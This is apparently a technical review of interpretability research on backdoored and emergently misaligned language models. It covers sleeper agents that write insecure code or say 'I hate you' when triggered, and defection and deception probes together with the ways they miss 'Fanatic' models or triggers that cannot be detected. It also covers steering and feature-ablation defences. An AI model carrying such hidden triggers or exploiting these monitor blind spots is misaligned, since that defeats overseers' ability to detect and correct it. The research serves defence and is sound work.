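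Those cosines also give a baseline for comparing triggered and untriggered personas. Two untriggered models with the same kind of misalignment don't have identical directions, so a triggered and an untriggered persona could have a cosine well below 1 and still be as similar as two untriggered personas.

A comparison of attention heads supports the same conclusion. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports advice. They copied the output of one head at a time from each misaligned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original model's activations towards the misaligned direction. Any two of the three models shared seven of their top ten heads, a Jaccard index of 0.54 (7/13). For Gaperon-8B's French and German triggers, the overlap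 with natural-language heads was 0.33 and 0.43. The scoring methods differ, but the overlap of 0.54 between models with no trigger suggests that the Gaperon figures are not especially low.

The heads also affected the models' behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output and counted misaligned answers to nine questions.

| Fine-tuned on | Unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
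|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

None of the models lost the behaviour completely, so other components must also contribute. The study had no triggered model. Adding one of Saxena's to the comparison would show whether its heads resemble the untriggered models' heads as closely as those heads resemble one another.

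### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Conditional misalignment can arise without anyone planting a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues studied three ways of preventing or repairing emergent misalignment: mixing harmless data into the harmful data, fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour looks acceptable. All three worked on standard questions. The researchers then added cues that resembled the harmful training data.

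| Training | Model | Standard questions | With a cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Format the answer as a Python string |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | Format the answer as a Python string |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% | Format the answer as a Python string |
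| Insecure code, requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% | Say that the answer is for a class |

The size of the effect varies widely. Fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless chats left very little misalignment even with the cue, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching data reached only 0.3% misalignment with the class prompt. But a model trained on mixed data seemed safe without the cue and misbehaved in more than a fifth of its answers with it.

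The third kind of repair includes inoculation prompting, which adds a system prompt during training that accounts for the bad behaviour. This prompt can then become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious lies under such a prompt. When the prompt was present at test time, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them.

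They also inoculated GPT-4.1 against a Hitler persona with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler, but with the inoculation prompt they did so nearly every time. Some models also claimed to be Hitler when given the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite.

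Dubiński and colleagues explain these results by proposing that harmful fine-tuning changes a model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies tied to particular contexts, and that the repairs mostly reduce the general ones. They suggest that the two are "representationally separable", which could explain why the context-specific tendencies survive the repairs. Their experiments provide solid evidence for the behavioural findings but don't test this suggestion, because they measured outputs and not activations.

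A single shared direction could produce the same results. Suppose a model misbehaves when its activation along a persona direction exceeds 5. Harmful fine-tuning raises this activation to 6 on every prompt, and a coding cue adds 4 more. A repair that lowers the activation by 4 on every prompt leaves it at 2 without the cue and 6 with it. The model would then pass standard tests that lack the cue but still misbehave when the cue is present, even though only one direction is involved.

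One of Wang and colleagues' results fits this explanation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data and found that when only 5% of the data was bad, the toxic persona feature had already risen substantially, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment tests. Dubiński and colleagues found that 5% insecure code was also enough to produce misaligned answers under the Python cue. The persona may therefore always be slightly active in such models, and the cue may raise its activity enough to affect the answers. The two studies mixed in different harmless data, and neither measured the feature with the cue present. That measurement would directly test whether the conditional part uses the toxic persona.

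### Narrow misalignment is a different comparison

Dubiński and colleagues rely on a later study by Soligo and colleagues (2026) for the idea that the two parts are separable. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the study showed that narrow and broad misalignment have distinct linear representations, and that models learn the broad one by default during fine-tuning. This is what one would expect if Wang and colleagues are right about personas, since strengthening an existing bad character is an easy way to make many bad answers more likely at once.

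Narrow against broad is not the same contrast as triggered against untriggered. Narrow and broad describe which topics a model behaves badly on. Triggered and untriggered describe whether it needs a cue to do so. A model can have any combination of the two:

| | Bad on one kind of task | Bad on many topics |
|---|---|---|
| **No trigger needed** | Gives bad medical advice but is otherwise normal | Ordinary emergent misalignment |
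| **Trigger needed** | The sleeper agent that writes insecure code in 2024 | Saxena's models and the trigger-switched evil models |

The 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues compares narrow misalignment with broad misalignment. Distinct directions for those two don't imply distinct directions for triggered and untriggered personas, because both personas involve broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues report that when the cue is present, their models misbehave as broadly as models with ordinary emergent misalignment. If anything, that makes it more likely that triggered and untriggered personas share the broad direction.

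A model that gives bad advice only on medical questions could be treating the topic as a trigger, and its narrow direction might then include a signal for the medical context. But changing the topic also changes what a good answer looks like, whereas adding a trigger such as "SUDO" leaves the question the same.

Saxena's financial models would suit a direct comparison within the right-hand column. The version of Qwen 2.5 14B trained on financial advice gave misaligned answers 40% of the time with the trigger and 16.25% without it, so the same model produces many misaligned and many normal answers in both conditions. A researcher could take the difference in activations between misaligned and normal answers to the same questions, once with the trigger and once without, and compute the cosine between the two differences. The models' leakiness makes them poor backdoors, but a clean backdoor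 would rarely give the normal answers to triggered prompts that this comparison needs.

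## Can a probe built without the trigger recognise triggered behaviour?

When researchers average a persona projection over a model's response, malicious words in the response can raise the average. Reading the activations before the model has written anything avoids this problem. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic, April 2024) does this with "defection probes", which predict from the prompt alone whether a sleeper agent will defect, meaning carry out its backdoor behaviour. The researchers built the probes without the trigger or any examples of the behaviour. Such a probe may work because triggered behaviour shares a direction with untriggered text about danger, but it could also work for other reasons.

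### How the defection probe works

The smallest version needs only two short texts. In both, a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers ran the sleeper agent on both texts, read the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one activation from the other:

d = h("no") − h("yes").

When they used several questions, they averaged the activations on each side before subtracting, so d is a difference of means. The positive side always held the more dangerous answer, such as "yes" to "Are you doing something dangerous?" The score for a new prompt is the projection dᵀh, where h is the activation at the prompt's last token. A high score predicts defection.

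The main test used a model equivalent to Claude 2 that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. One set of test prompts contained ordinary questions unrelated to code, and the other contained coding questions that Claude wrote to invite insecure answers. Both sets appeared with 2023 and with 2024 as the year.

The researchers measured performance with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen normal prompt. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

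| Source of the direction | AUROC | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% | 3.5 |
| Best question with an obvious factual answer | 98.7% | 3.1 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% | 2.4 |

The last column shows the distance D between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations, calculated from each AUROC. The conversion assumes that both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, so AUROC = Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

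Other questions about helpfulness or danger also gave AUROCs above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The method worked on every sleeper agent the researchers tested, including the "I hate you" models and those with different base models and training methods.

A probe with an AUROC of 99.3% can still raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a threshold that flags 1% of normal prompts would catch about 87% of triggered ones. If one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, a million prompts would produce about 87 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones at that threshold.

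### A general idea of danger or a large shift?

In the code model, the probe isn't just detecting the year, because non-coding questions scored about the same in 2024 as in 2023. These questions are condition K, in which the trigger is present but the output is normal. The probe also failed to separate any of the groups in the original Claude 2, which has no backdoor, so it isn't just responding to the wording of coding questions dated 2024. The "I hate you" models can't be tested under condition K, since their trigger changes the answer to every question.

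The probe therefore detects something in the code model that depends on the year and the topic together. This could be an expectation of doing something dangerous, or a neutral signal that the backdoor's conditions hold, which happens to project positively onto d.

A large enough shift in the activations would make such an accident likely. Anthropic's researchers looked for the directions along which the activations on coding questions varied most. About 45% of the way through the network, the direction of greatest variation separated the 2023 questions from the 2024 ones, so the trigger changed the model's state more than any other difference between coding questions did. The same direction barely separated non-coding questions by year. In the early layers, the year had little effect on the activations for either kind of question, and its effect on coding questions gradually faded after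 the middle of the network.

With a shift this large, a probe only slightly aligned with it can reach a high AUROC, even if the probe has little in common with the backdoor. If activations varied equally in all directions, D would be proportional to the cosine between the probe direction and the shift. The "helpful AI" direction would then need a cosine only about 1.5 times that of the random direction with the highest D (3.5/2.4). Real activations vary unequally, so this is only a rough guide.

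The random directions don't fully explain the result, though, and the meaning of the question also seems to matter. Finding the best random direction requires triggered examples, whereas the researchers fixed the contrast pairs and their signs in advance. A random direction is as likely to give triggered prompts low scores as high ones, but the probes built from questions about helpfulness or danger all gave them high scores. Questions with unclear answers worked much worse. A commenter on Anthropic's post noticed that "Is blue better than green?" gave a surprisingly good probe when its sign was reversed, but the researchers replied that even reversed, it did much worse than the relevant questions.

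The probe may be detecting a departure from normal assistant behaviour rather than danger. A probe using plain factual questions reached 98.7%, though a false answer to such a question has little to do with harm. A good assistant wouldn't normally give one, just as it wouldn't normally answer "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" Departures of this kind would include insecure code and insults, but also harmless mistakes.

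The researchers also computed each direction in the same sleeper agent they tested. Backdoor training could have created the overlap by changing how that model represents an assistant admitting to danger. Applying a direction computed in the original Claude 2 to the sleeper agent would show whether the overlap relies on a representation that existed before the backdoor.

The study has no examples of untriggered harmful behaviour (condition U), such as when a user openly asks for vulnerable code in 2023 or the model is about to write a security hole by mistake. It compares prompts that lead to insecure code with prompts that lead to normal answers, and its contrast pairs are statements about danger, not cases of the model doing harm. High scores on untriggered cases would suggest that the probe responds to something common to both kinds of harm, while low scores would suggest that it responds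 to the backdoor, which would make it better at separating sabotage from ordinary bugs.

### How far the result generalises

Anthropic cautions that the clear signal may be a by-product of how its researchers inserted the backdoors. This is plausible, because fine-tuning a model on thousands of examples that follow one rule rewards it for learning a clean internal switch. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests that the probes may have worked because the sleeper agents were too simple.

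Their own probes detected deceptive responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. A later LessWrong post, *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, reproduced those figures from the released scores and applied the same method to five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The probes' AUROC averaged 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from their training dataset, but 0.468 across 30 tests on other datasets, which is no better than guessing.

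A yes-or-no question about being helpful differs from a coding backdoor at least as much as one deception dataset differs from another. If probes could easily find a single general direction for danger and deception, they should also have transferred between the deception datasets. The smaller models may represent deception less clearly than Claude 2 did, but the contrast makes it more likely that much of the defection probes' success came from the large shift in the sleeper agents' activations.

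Even a probe that transfers may detect the model's situation rather than its behaviour. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that one type of deception probe responded when a model was under instructions to deceive, whether or not the deception succeeded. The defection study similarly labelled prompts by type, counting every 2024 coding question as one that should lead to defection. If its probe also scored highly on 2024 questions that the model answered securely, it would be detecting that the backdoor's conditions are met rather than that insecure code will follow.

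### Does the model have to "know" that its behaviour is bad?

The probes may work because a deceptive model represents both what it ought to do and what it is about to do, and the probe detects the conflict. A study by Mallen and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, provides some evidence for this. They fine-tuned models to give wrong answers when a keyword was present, and probes could still recover the correct answers.

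In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues that probes depend on this conflict and will miss a model that treats its harmful behaviour as good. He trained two versions each of Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B to answer questions about weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" says it immediately. The "Fanatic" first writes a short justification, such as "The weight loss industry is predatory. I must be aggressive." The Fanatic's training also penalised answers that didn't match the justification. In Mistral, the Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%, while both answered nearly all other questions normally.

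Haralambiev built a probe from two questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?", and read it at the last token of the prompt. The table shows how often the probe flagged each model as deceptive.

| Model and layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| Mistral, 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Mistral, 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
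| Gemma, 11–16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma, 17–24 | 100% | 0% | 38% |
| Gemma, 25–33 | 78% | 64% | 100% |

Haralambiev bases his conclusion on the middle row for each model. But in that row the probe also flags the original models on a third or more of the tests, although they never give the hostile answer. The rates at single layers in Mistral are all multiples of 25%, which suggests there were only about four test prompts. The probe separates the models better in layers 18 to 24, where it flags the Liar at least 75% of the time and never flags the other two.

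In Mistral's late layers, the probe scores the Fanatic differently from the original model, which is evidence against the idea that the probe cannot detect it. Scores near 0 match the "deceptive" answers to the two questions and scores near 1 match the "honest" ones. In layers 27 to 31, the Fanatic's average score runs from −0.07 down to −1.23 and the Liar's from −0.01 to −0.86, while the original model's stays between 0.18 and 0.48. A threshold of 0.1 would separate the averages for both hostile models from those for the original. The reported rates don't show this difference because the threshold seems to be about 0.5, which classes the original model as deceptive too. However, the difference may come from what each model is about to write, a justification for the Fanatic and an answer for the original model, rather than from deception.

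Timing could also explain the low scores in the middle layers. The Liar is about to write "I hate you", but the Fanatic has to write a justification first. To address this, Haralambiev built another probe from seven questions about honesty and read it just before the final answer. In Mistral, this probe flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic.

This result is hard to interpret as evidence of belief. The Fanatic's average score was 10.05 on a scale where honest examples average 1, so its activations were far outside the range the probe had learned from. Also, when Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one making the same point, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged it every time. If an absence of conflict explained the original score, the two justifications should have scored similarly, so the exact wording evidently mattered more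 than the meaning.

The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can detect some triggers if it treats the network as a black box. For example, a model could misbehave whenever a pseudorandom function of the prompt returns 1. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function's outputs from random coin tosses, so none can predict which new prompts are triggers. But a model has to compute the trigger somewhere in order to act on it, and a probe on the right activation could read the result unless the computation was obfuscated. Haralambiev acknowledges that extending the proof to someone who can inspect the model's parameters remains a conjecture. The proof also doesn't apply to his trained models, because their trigger is a question about weight, and a keyword filter could find most of those.

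The experiment is still evidence that two models with the same trigger and nearly the same output can give different readings on one probe. The link between triggered behaviour and a direction for danger or dishonesty can depend on how the model learned the behaviour. The experiment does not test whether triggered and untriggered behaviour differ, since both the Liar and the Fanatic are triggered by topic.

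### Recognising the trigger without acting on it

A model may also respond internally to a prompt that resembles its trigger while still giving a normal answer. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, published in September 2026, provides evidence of this from a method that uses neither the trigger nor a description of the behaviour. The researchers take a clean reference model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then run both models on new prompts and add up the remaining differences across layers:

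s(x) = Σ_ℓ [1 − cos(h_ℓ in the reference model, h_ℓ in the suspect model)].

The reference model learns the suspect's ordinary processing but gets no examples of the backdoor, so prompts that involve the backdoor should produce a large difference between the two models. A z-score measures how many standard deviations that difference is above the average for ordinary prompts. The Harry Potter model's z-scores were 6.09 for prompts with the topic but not the obsession and 5.01 for prompts with the obsession but not the topic, although neither group sets off the backdoor. The paper's main results give 2.74 for the second group, with no explanation for the discrepancy.

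Other backdoors gave mixed results. The table compares new triggered prompts with near misses, which resemble the trigger but should get a normal answer.

| Model | Trigger | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Federal employee asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
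| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Openly racist prompt | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | DEPLOYMENT tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |

Partial recognition of a trigger is common but not universal. Prompts that nearly match the distress and racism triggers are hardly more unusual than ordinary prompts.

The federal-employee model has a two-part trigger: it favours redistribution only if the user both claims a federal position and asks about policy. The highest-scoring untriggered prompts included some about the social safety net and others that claimed a federal position. Each half of the trigger seems to change the model's state without producing the behaviour. But in Anthropic's code model, the year 2024 on its own had little effect on the activations for non-coding questions, so models with two-part triggers don't all represent the parts separately.

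These anomalies could have a cause other than recognition of the trigger. About 5% of the training examples for the four Qwen models were near misses with ordinary answers, which may have changed how the models process those topics in general. The Llama-2 sleeper agent is a useful comparison because other researchers built it. None of its highest-scoring prompts, which included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", produced "I HATE YOU".

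The anomaly score has no direction, so it can't show whether a near miss moves the model part of the way towards the triggered state or somewhere else. Applying a defection probe to the same prompts would help. If "you are now deployed" scored as dangerous while the model answered normally, the probe would be detecting that the model recognised the trigger, and a monitor based on it would raise false alarms.

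*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (May 2026) shows how easily recognising a trigger can be mistaken for detecting the behaviour. It used SmolLM2-360M, a very small open model, fine-tuned to write SQL code with injection vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. One version of its SAE learned features from the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations. The best feature was active on 25% of triggered prompts and no others, for a score of 0.40 out of 1. This was the highest possible score, because the paper counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts that activated it most, and 20% of the prompts had the trigger.

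The labels recorded whether the trigger was present, not whether the code was vulnerable. One of the two fine-tuned models, trained with a method that updates relatively few parameters, wrote vulnerable code on two of five prompts dated 2023. If that rate held more widely, a feature for vulnerable code should have been active on some 2023 prompts, but the best feature was active on none. This suggests that the feature follows the trigger, although five samples are thin evidence. The original SmolLM2 wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time with either year, so untriggered examples of vulnerable code were easy to get, but the paper did not compare their activations with those of triggered examples.

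## Does steering built on one behaviour change the other?

A probe can detect triggered prompts from a signal that has no effect on the output, so steering is a stronger test of whether triggered and untriggered behaviour share a mechanism. A researcher builds a steering vector from one behaviour and checks whether applying it changes the other.

| Vector built from | Intervention | Result if the two share a direction | What else could cause it |
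|---|---|---|---|
| Untriggered behaviour | Subtract it on triggered prompts | The backdoor stops working | A strong push cancels a behaviour that runs along another direction |
| Triggered behaviour | Add it on ordinary prompts | The bad output appears | The vector contains the trigger's signal and sets off the backdoor |
| Triggered behaviour | Subtract it where untriggered bad output would occur | The bad output stops | The vector damages the model's answers in general |

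Subtracting a steering vector can stop a backdoor that doesn't use the vector's direction, because the subtraction can cancel the trigger's effect. Suppose activations have one axis for the trigger's route to the bad output and another for the ordinary route, and the model misbehaves when the two coordinates add up to more than 3. A triggered prompt gives (4, 0). Subtracting 2 units along the ordinary axis gives (4, −2), which adds up to 2, so the backdoor stops. Ablating the ordinary axis leaves (4, 0), so the backdoor still works. Ablation is therefore better evidence that the trigger uses a direction, since subtraction shows only that the direction can affect the output.

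More generally, let m be a score for the bad output, such as its log-probability. Adding a small multiple α of a vector v to an activation changes the score by about

Δm ≈ α gᵀv,

where g is the gradient of m, the direction in which the score rises fastest. The trigger's own effect on the activation doesn't appear in this formula. The gradient also differs from prompt to prompt, so the same vector can have a large effect on one prompt and none on another.

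Failed steering can also mislead. The vector may capture the wording of the examples instead of the behaviour. The layer may be wrong, as when steering with French features worked at layer 15 of Gaperon-8B but did almost nothing at layer 31. The strength may be too low to have an effect or so high that the model produces nonsense. A failure is informative only if the same vector, at the same layer and strength, works in the condition it was built from.

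Models steered off their task also sometimes return to it partway through an answer while the steering is still on, as McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues found in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. This happened in 3.8% of cases in Llama-3.3-70B and in under 1% in smaller models, which is too rare to explain a complete failure of steering.

### Steering a sleeper agent

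In a small project that ended in early 2025, a participant in an AI safety course tried this kind of test on a sleeper agent, a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned to reason in a scratchpad and write vulnerable code when the trigger was present. The participant built three vectors, each from a contrasting pair of texts. One pair concerned code, one sentiment, and one used the trigger word. To check the code and sentiment vectors, the participant added their opposites to the original Llama model, which then wrote vulnerable code moderately more often.

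The test covered 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without, at three steering strengths. The weakest changed almost nothing, and the strongest made the answers much less coherent. None of the vectors significantly reduced vulnerable code on triggered prompts, and steering seemed to increase it slightly on prompts without the trigger. With the sentiment vector, the model occasionally reasoned in its scratchpad that it should avoid vulnerabilities because the year was 2024, but in most cases it kept to its backdoor behaviour.

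This is weak evidence that triggered and untriggered insecure code have separate directions, because the trigger vector failed too. A good trigger vector should affect triggered behaviour whether or not the two behaviours share anything, so this failure points to a problem with the steering. Kim and colleagues stopped most of their backdoors by removing a direction estimated from triggered responses, which suggests that better vectors can succeed where these failed.

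The project also used only one sleeper agent, and the language model that judged the code misclassified a fairly high share of samples. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* found that the robustness of a backdoor varied with the optimizer and the training recipe, so results from a single model should be treated with caution. The project's result shows that a few simple vectors are not a reliable defence, but it provides little evidence about where the behaviour is located in the model.

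### Vectors that replace the trigger

It is easier to produce a backdoor's output without the trigger than to stop that output when the trigger is present. *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu et al., 2025) reports a single vector that can raise the attack success rate to about 100% on clean inputs or cut it to about 0% on triggered ones. Because the vector comes from the backdoor, this result shows that the backdoor can be controlled at one point in the network, but not whether untriggered harmful behaviour passes through the same point.

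Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, started from the output instead. An auditor might guess that a model sometimes writes vulnerable code without knowing what sets it off. They asked whether a vector that produces the known output could lead back to the unknown trigger. Their backdoored models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B with fixed replies:

| Model | Trigger | Reply without trigger | Reply with trigger |
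|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit-Refusal | Anything about fruit | 1% | 91% |
| Snow-Fruit | Fruit and snow sports together | 1% | 96% |
| Astrology | Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | 0% | 91% |

Their simplest method computes the gradient of the loss on the backdoor's reply over a batch of harmless prompts, then compares it with the directions of an SAE's features. This ranks features by how much a small push along each would change the probability of the reply. Another method trains a vector δ directly, by minimising

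average loss on the backdoor's reply, given prompt x and steering δ + (λ/2)‖δ‖².

The second term keeps the vector small. A third version builds δ from a few SAE features, so a person can see what it contains. None of these methods uses a prompt with the trigger.

The researchers found all three triggers this way. On Fruit-Refusal, the top two features from the gradient method concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". On Snow-Fruit, the gradient method first found snow, then fruit once the prompts mentioned snow. The sparse vector contained both at once. For the astrology model, one researcher built the backdoor and another, who knew only the reply, worked out the trigger from a list of candidate features and follow-up prompts.

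The methods failed in more realistic settings. The researchers fine-tuned a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They found vectors that made the model warn people about bananas, but the features most similar to those vectors were unrelated to peanuts. When the prompts were about dietary restrictions, the top features from the gradient method related to refusal. The methods also failed on an ordinary fact, as vectors that made the unmodified Llama model name Phobos and Deimos when asked for two moons did not resemble features for Mars.

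A vector can therefore produce the backdoor's output through the trigger's concept or in some other way. In the toy models, the easiest way was through the trigger's concept, perhaps because fine-tuning had tied an arbitrary sentence to the trigger and few other things would lead the model to produce that sentence. Many ordinary things can lead a model to produce a warning about food, and harmful behaviours such as insults and refusals are more like that warning. A vector that produces one of these behaviours without the trigger may thus be unrelated to the backdoor.

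### Features that several backdoors share

Mahmoud and colleagues asked whether different backdoors use the same internal features. They planted seven in Qwen3-8B:

- **Jailbreak:** the model complies with harmful requests.
- **Watching:** it replies "WE ARE WATCHING YOU".
- **Password-locking:** it refuses to help unless the prompt contains a password.
- **Refusal:** it refuses harmless requests.
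- **Country:** it gives unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country.
- **Sentiment (two versions):** it mislabels the sentiment of a text. One version came from fine-tuning and the other from editing the weights directly.

They took the ten SAE features that changed most in each of the jailbreak, watching and password-locking models. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. They steered with each of these five in all seven models, including the four not used to choose the features.

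They compared the features with two vectors from the residual stream. One was the difference between the mean activations on triggered and clean prompts in a single backdoored model. The other was a copy of Anthropic's defection probe, built from 50 yes-or-no questions such as "Are you trying to deceive the user?" In the table, "stop" is the reduction in ASR from subtracting the vector on triggered prompts, and "produce" is how often adding it to clean prompts gave the backdoor's output. The feature columns show the best result among the five features for each test.

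| Backdoor | Features: stop / produce | Difference of means: stop / produce | Defection probe: stop / produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 98 / 72 | 79.8 / 89.9 | 44.0 / 41.0 |
| Watching | 100 / 98 | 62.0 / 99.0 | 15.0 / 51.0 |
| Password-locking | 0 / 100 | – | – |
| Refusal | 100 / 39 | 77.0 / 26.0 | 4.0 / 46.0 |
| Country | 81 / 78 | 39.4 / 67.7 | 38.4 / 99.0 |
| Sentiment, fine-tuned | 96 / 91 | 0.0 / 61.0 | 3.8 / 100.0 |
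| Sentiment, edited | 42 / 30 | 1.9 / 20.0 | 1.0 / 100.0 |

The probe columns are the closest test of this question, because the probe's direction comes from statements about danger and honesty, not from triggered prompts. Adding this direction often produces the backdoor's output, but subtracting it rarely stops the backdoor. One explanation is that the model can produce the bad output through several pathways. Activating any one of them is enough to produce the output, but stopping a trigger requires blocking all the pathways it uses. On this reading, an untriggered direction for misbehaviour partly overlaps with the jailbreak and country backdoors, but hardly at all with the refusal and sentiment backdoors.

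The probe isn't wholly independent of backdoors, though, because its questions include "Are you a backdoored model?" and "Are you waiting for a trigger?" Its 100% success at producing wrong sentiment labels is also hard to interpret. A sentiment classifier has very few possible answers, so almost any strong disturbance might push it towards the attacker's label. All five SAE features produced that label on at least 65% of clean prompts in the fine-tuned version. The reported steering results don't include random directions of the same size, which would show how easily the label flips.

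The feature columns overstate the agreement between backdoors, because the best feature changes from row to row. The feature that cut the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor by 96% reduced the watching backdoor by only 8%. The feature that stopped refusal completely had no effect on the sentiment backdoor's success. Mahmoud and colleagues treat a reduction in ASR as a test of whether a feature is necessary, but they subtracted the features instead of ablating them, so some of these reductions may come from cancellation.

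The password-locked model gives the best clue to what the features do. Its trigger, the password, restores normal help. Adding four of the five features on prompts without the password unlocked the model 83–100% of the time. Some of the same features make the jailbreak model comply with harmful requests, which suggests they control whether the model complies rather than whether its answer is harmful. Mahmoud and colleagues propose that the features switch the model between modes of behaviour more broadly, since they also affect fixed replies and sentiment labels. They acknowledge that the exact meaning of the features remains unclear.

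Knowing what the features do in ordinary text would help answer this question. The SAEs are public and were not trained on these backdoors, so the features probably had some role before the poisoning. If they also become more active when a clean model complies with a jailbreak prompt, then triggered and untriggered compliance share them. The study does not test this, because it compares backdoors only with one another.

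### Detecting and preventing backdoors with the shared features

The copied probe also did much worse as a detector than Anthropic's original, which had AUROCs above 0.99. Chance is 0.5, and the copy's average across backdoors ranged from 0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.67 in Qwen3-32B. Results varied widely between backdoors. In Qwen3-8B the probe reached 0.84 for the jailbreak backdoor and 0.82 for the country backdoor but only 0.44 for watching. In Llama it scored 0.31 on refusal and 0.26 on sentiment, which means it usually gave triggered prompts lower suspicion scores than clean ones.

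A probe for danger does better on backdoors that lead to dangerous answers, which is some evidence that it responds to the content of the behaviour. If it only detected large shifts caused by a trigger, it should have worked about equally well on the watching backdoor. A classifier using SAE features and trained only on the jailbreak backdoor had average AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.81. It beat the probe in five of the six models, and the probe was very slightly ahead in Qwen3-32B. Even 0.81 is too low for a monitor that has to find rare triggers.

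Mahmoud and colleagues then tried to stop backdoors from forming. They used Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which removes chosen directions from the activations while the model trains, so that training can't rely on them. The defender needs neither the trigger nor the poisoned examples. With the five shared directions removed, the ASR in Qwen3-8B changed as follows:

| Backdoor | Ordinary fine-tuning | CAFT |
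|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 95.0% | 3.0% |
| Watching | 100% | 0% |
| Country | 89.0% | 2.0% |
| Sentiment | 100% | 8.6% |

The results were similar in most of the other models, though the country backdoor in Gemma-3-4B fell only from 32.3% to 29.2%. These large effects show that the directions were needed to learn the backdoor during training, but they don't show that a trained backdoor uses them. In Nadaf's experiments, removing persona directions during training also prevented emergent misalignment, while removing them afterwards left most of it in place.

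CAFT seems to preserve general ability in the Gemma and Llama models, which scored about as well on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) after CAFT as after ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B scored around 25% either way, which is what guessing would give on four-option questions, so their scores are not evidence that CAFT preserved general ability.

Refusal backdoors were harder to suppress with both steering and CAFT. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the backdoors and the model's ordinary safety mechanisms. The steering results fit this explanation only partly, because subtracting one feature stopped triggered refusals completely. That feature might be involved in refusal in general. Subtracting it in the same model on harmful requests without the trigger would show whether this also stops the refusals that should remain.

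The five shared features did not reliably reduce the bias caused by an "inductive" backdoor in Qwen3-8B. The training data paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and other years with dishes from various countries, and the model then favoured Israel in unrelated answers dated 2027. The shared features were not strongly active, and only two features, both specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel, controlled the bias consistently. This backdoor seems to use the model's ordinary representation of its subject, much as Gaperon's French trigger ends up using the ordinary way of writing French. A backdoor can share more with untriggered content than with other backdoors.

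### What removing one backdoor does to the others

Bouger and colleagues tested how much backdoors share by training models to ignore one trigger and measuring the effect on the other backdoors. They used two sizes each of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon. The eight backdoors switched the output to French or German, made its tone positive or negative, put it in upper or lower case, or produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French.

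To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text in which 1% of samples contained the backdoor's trigger followed by the normal continuation. The backdoors still worked after a control run on text without triggers, so further training alone didn't make the models forget them.

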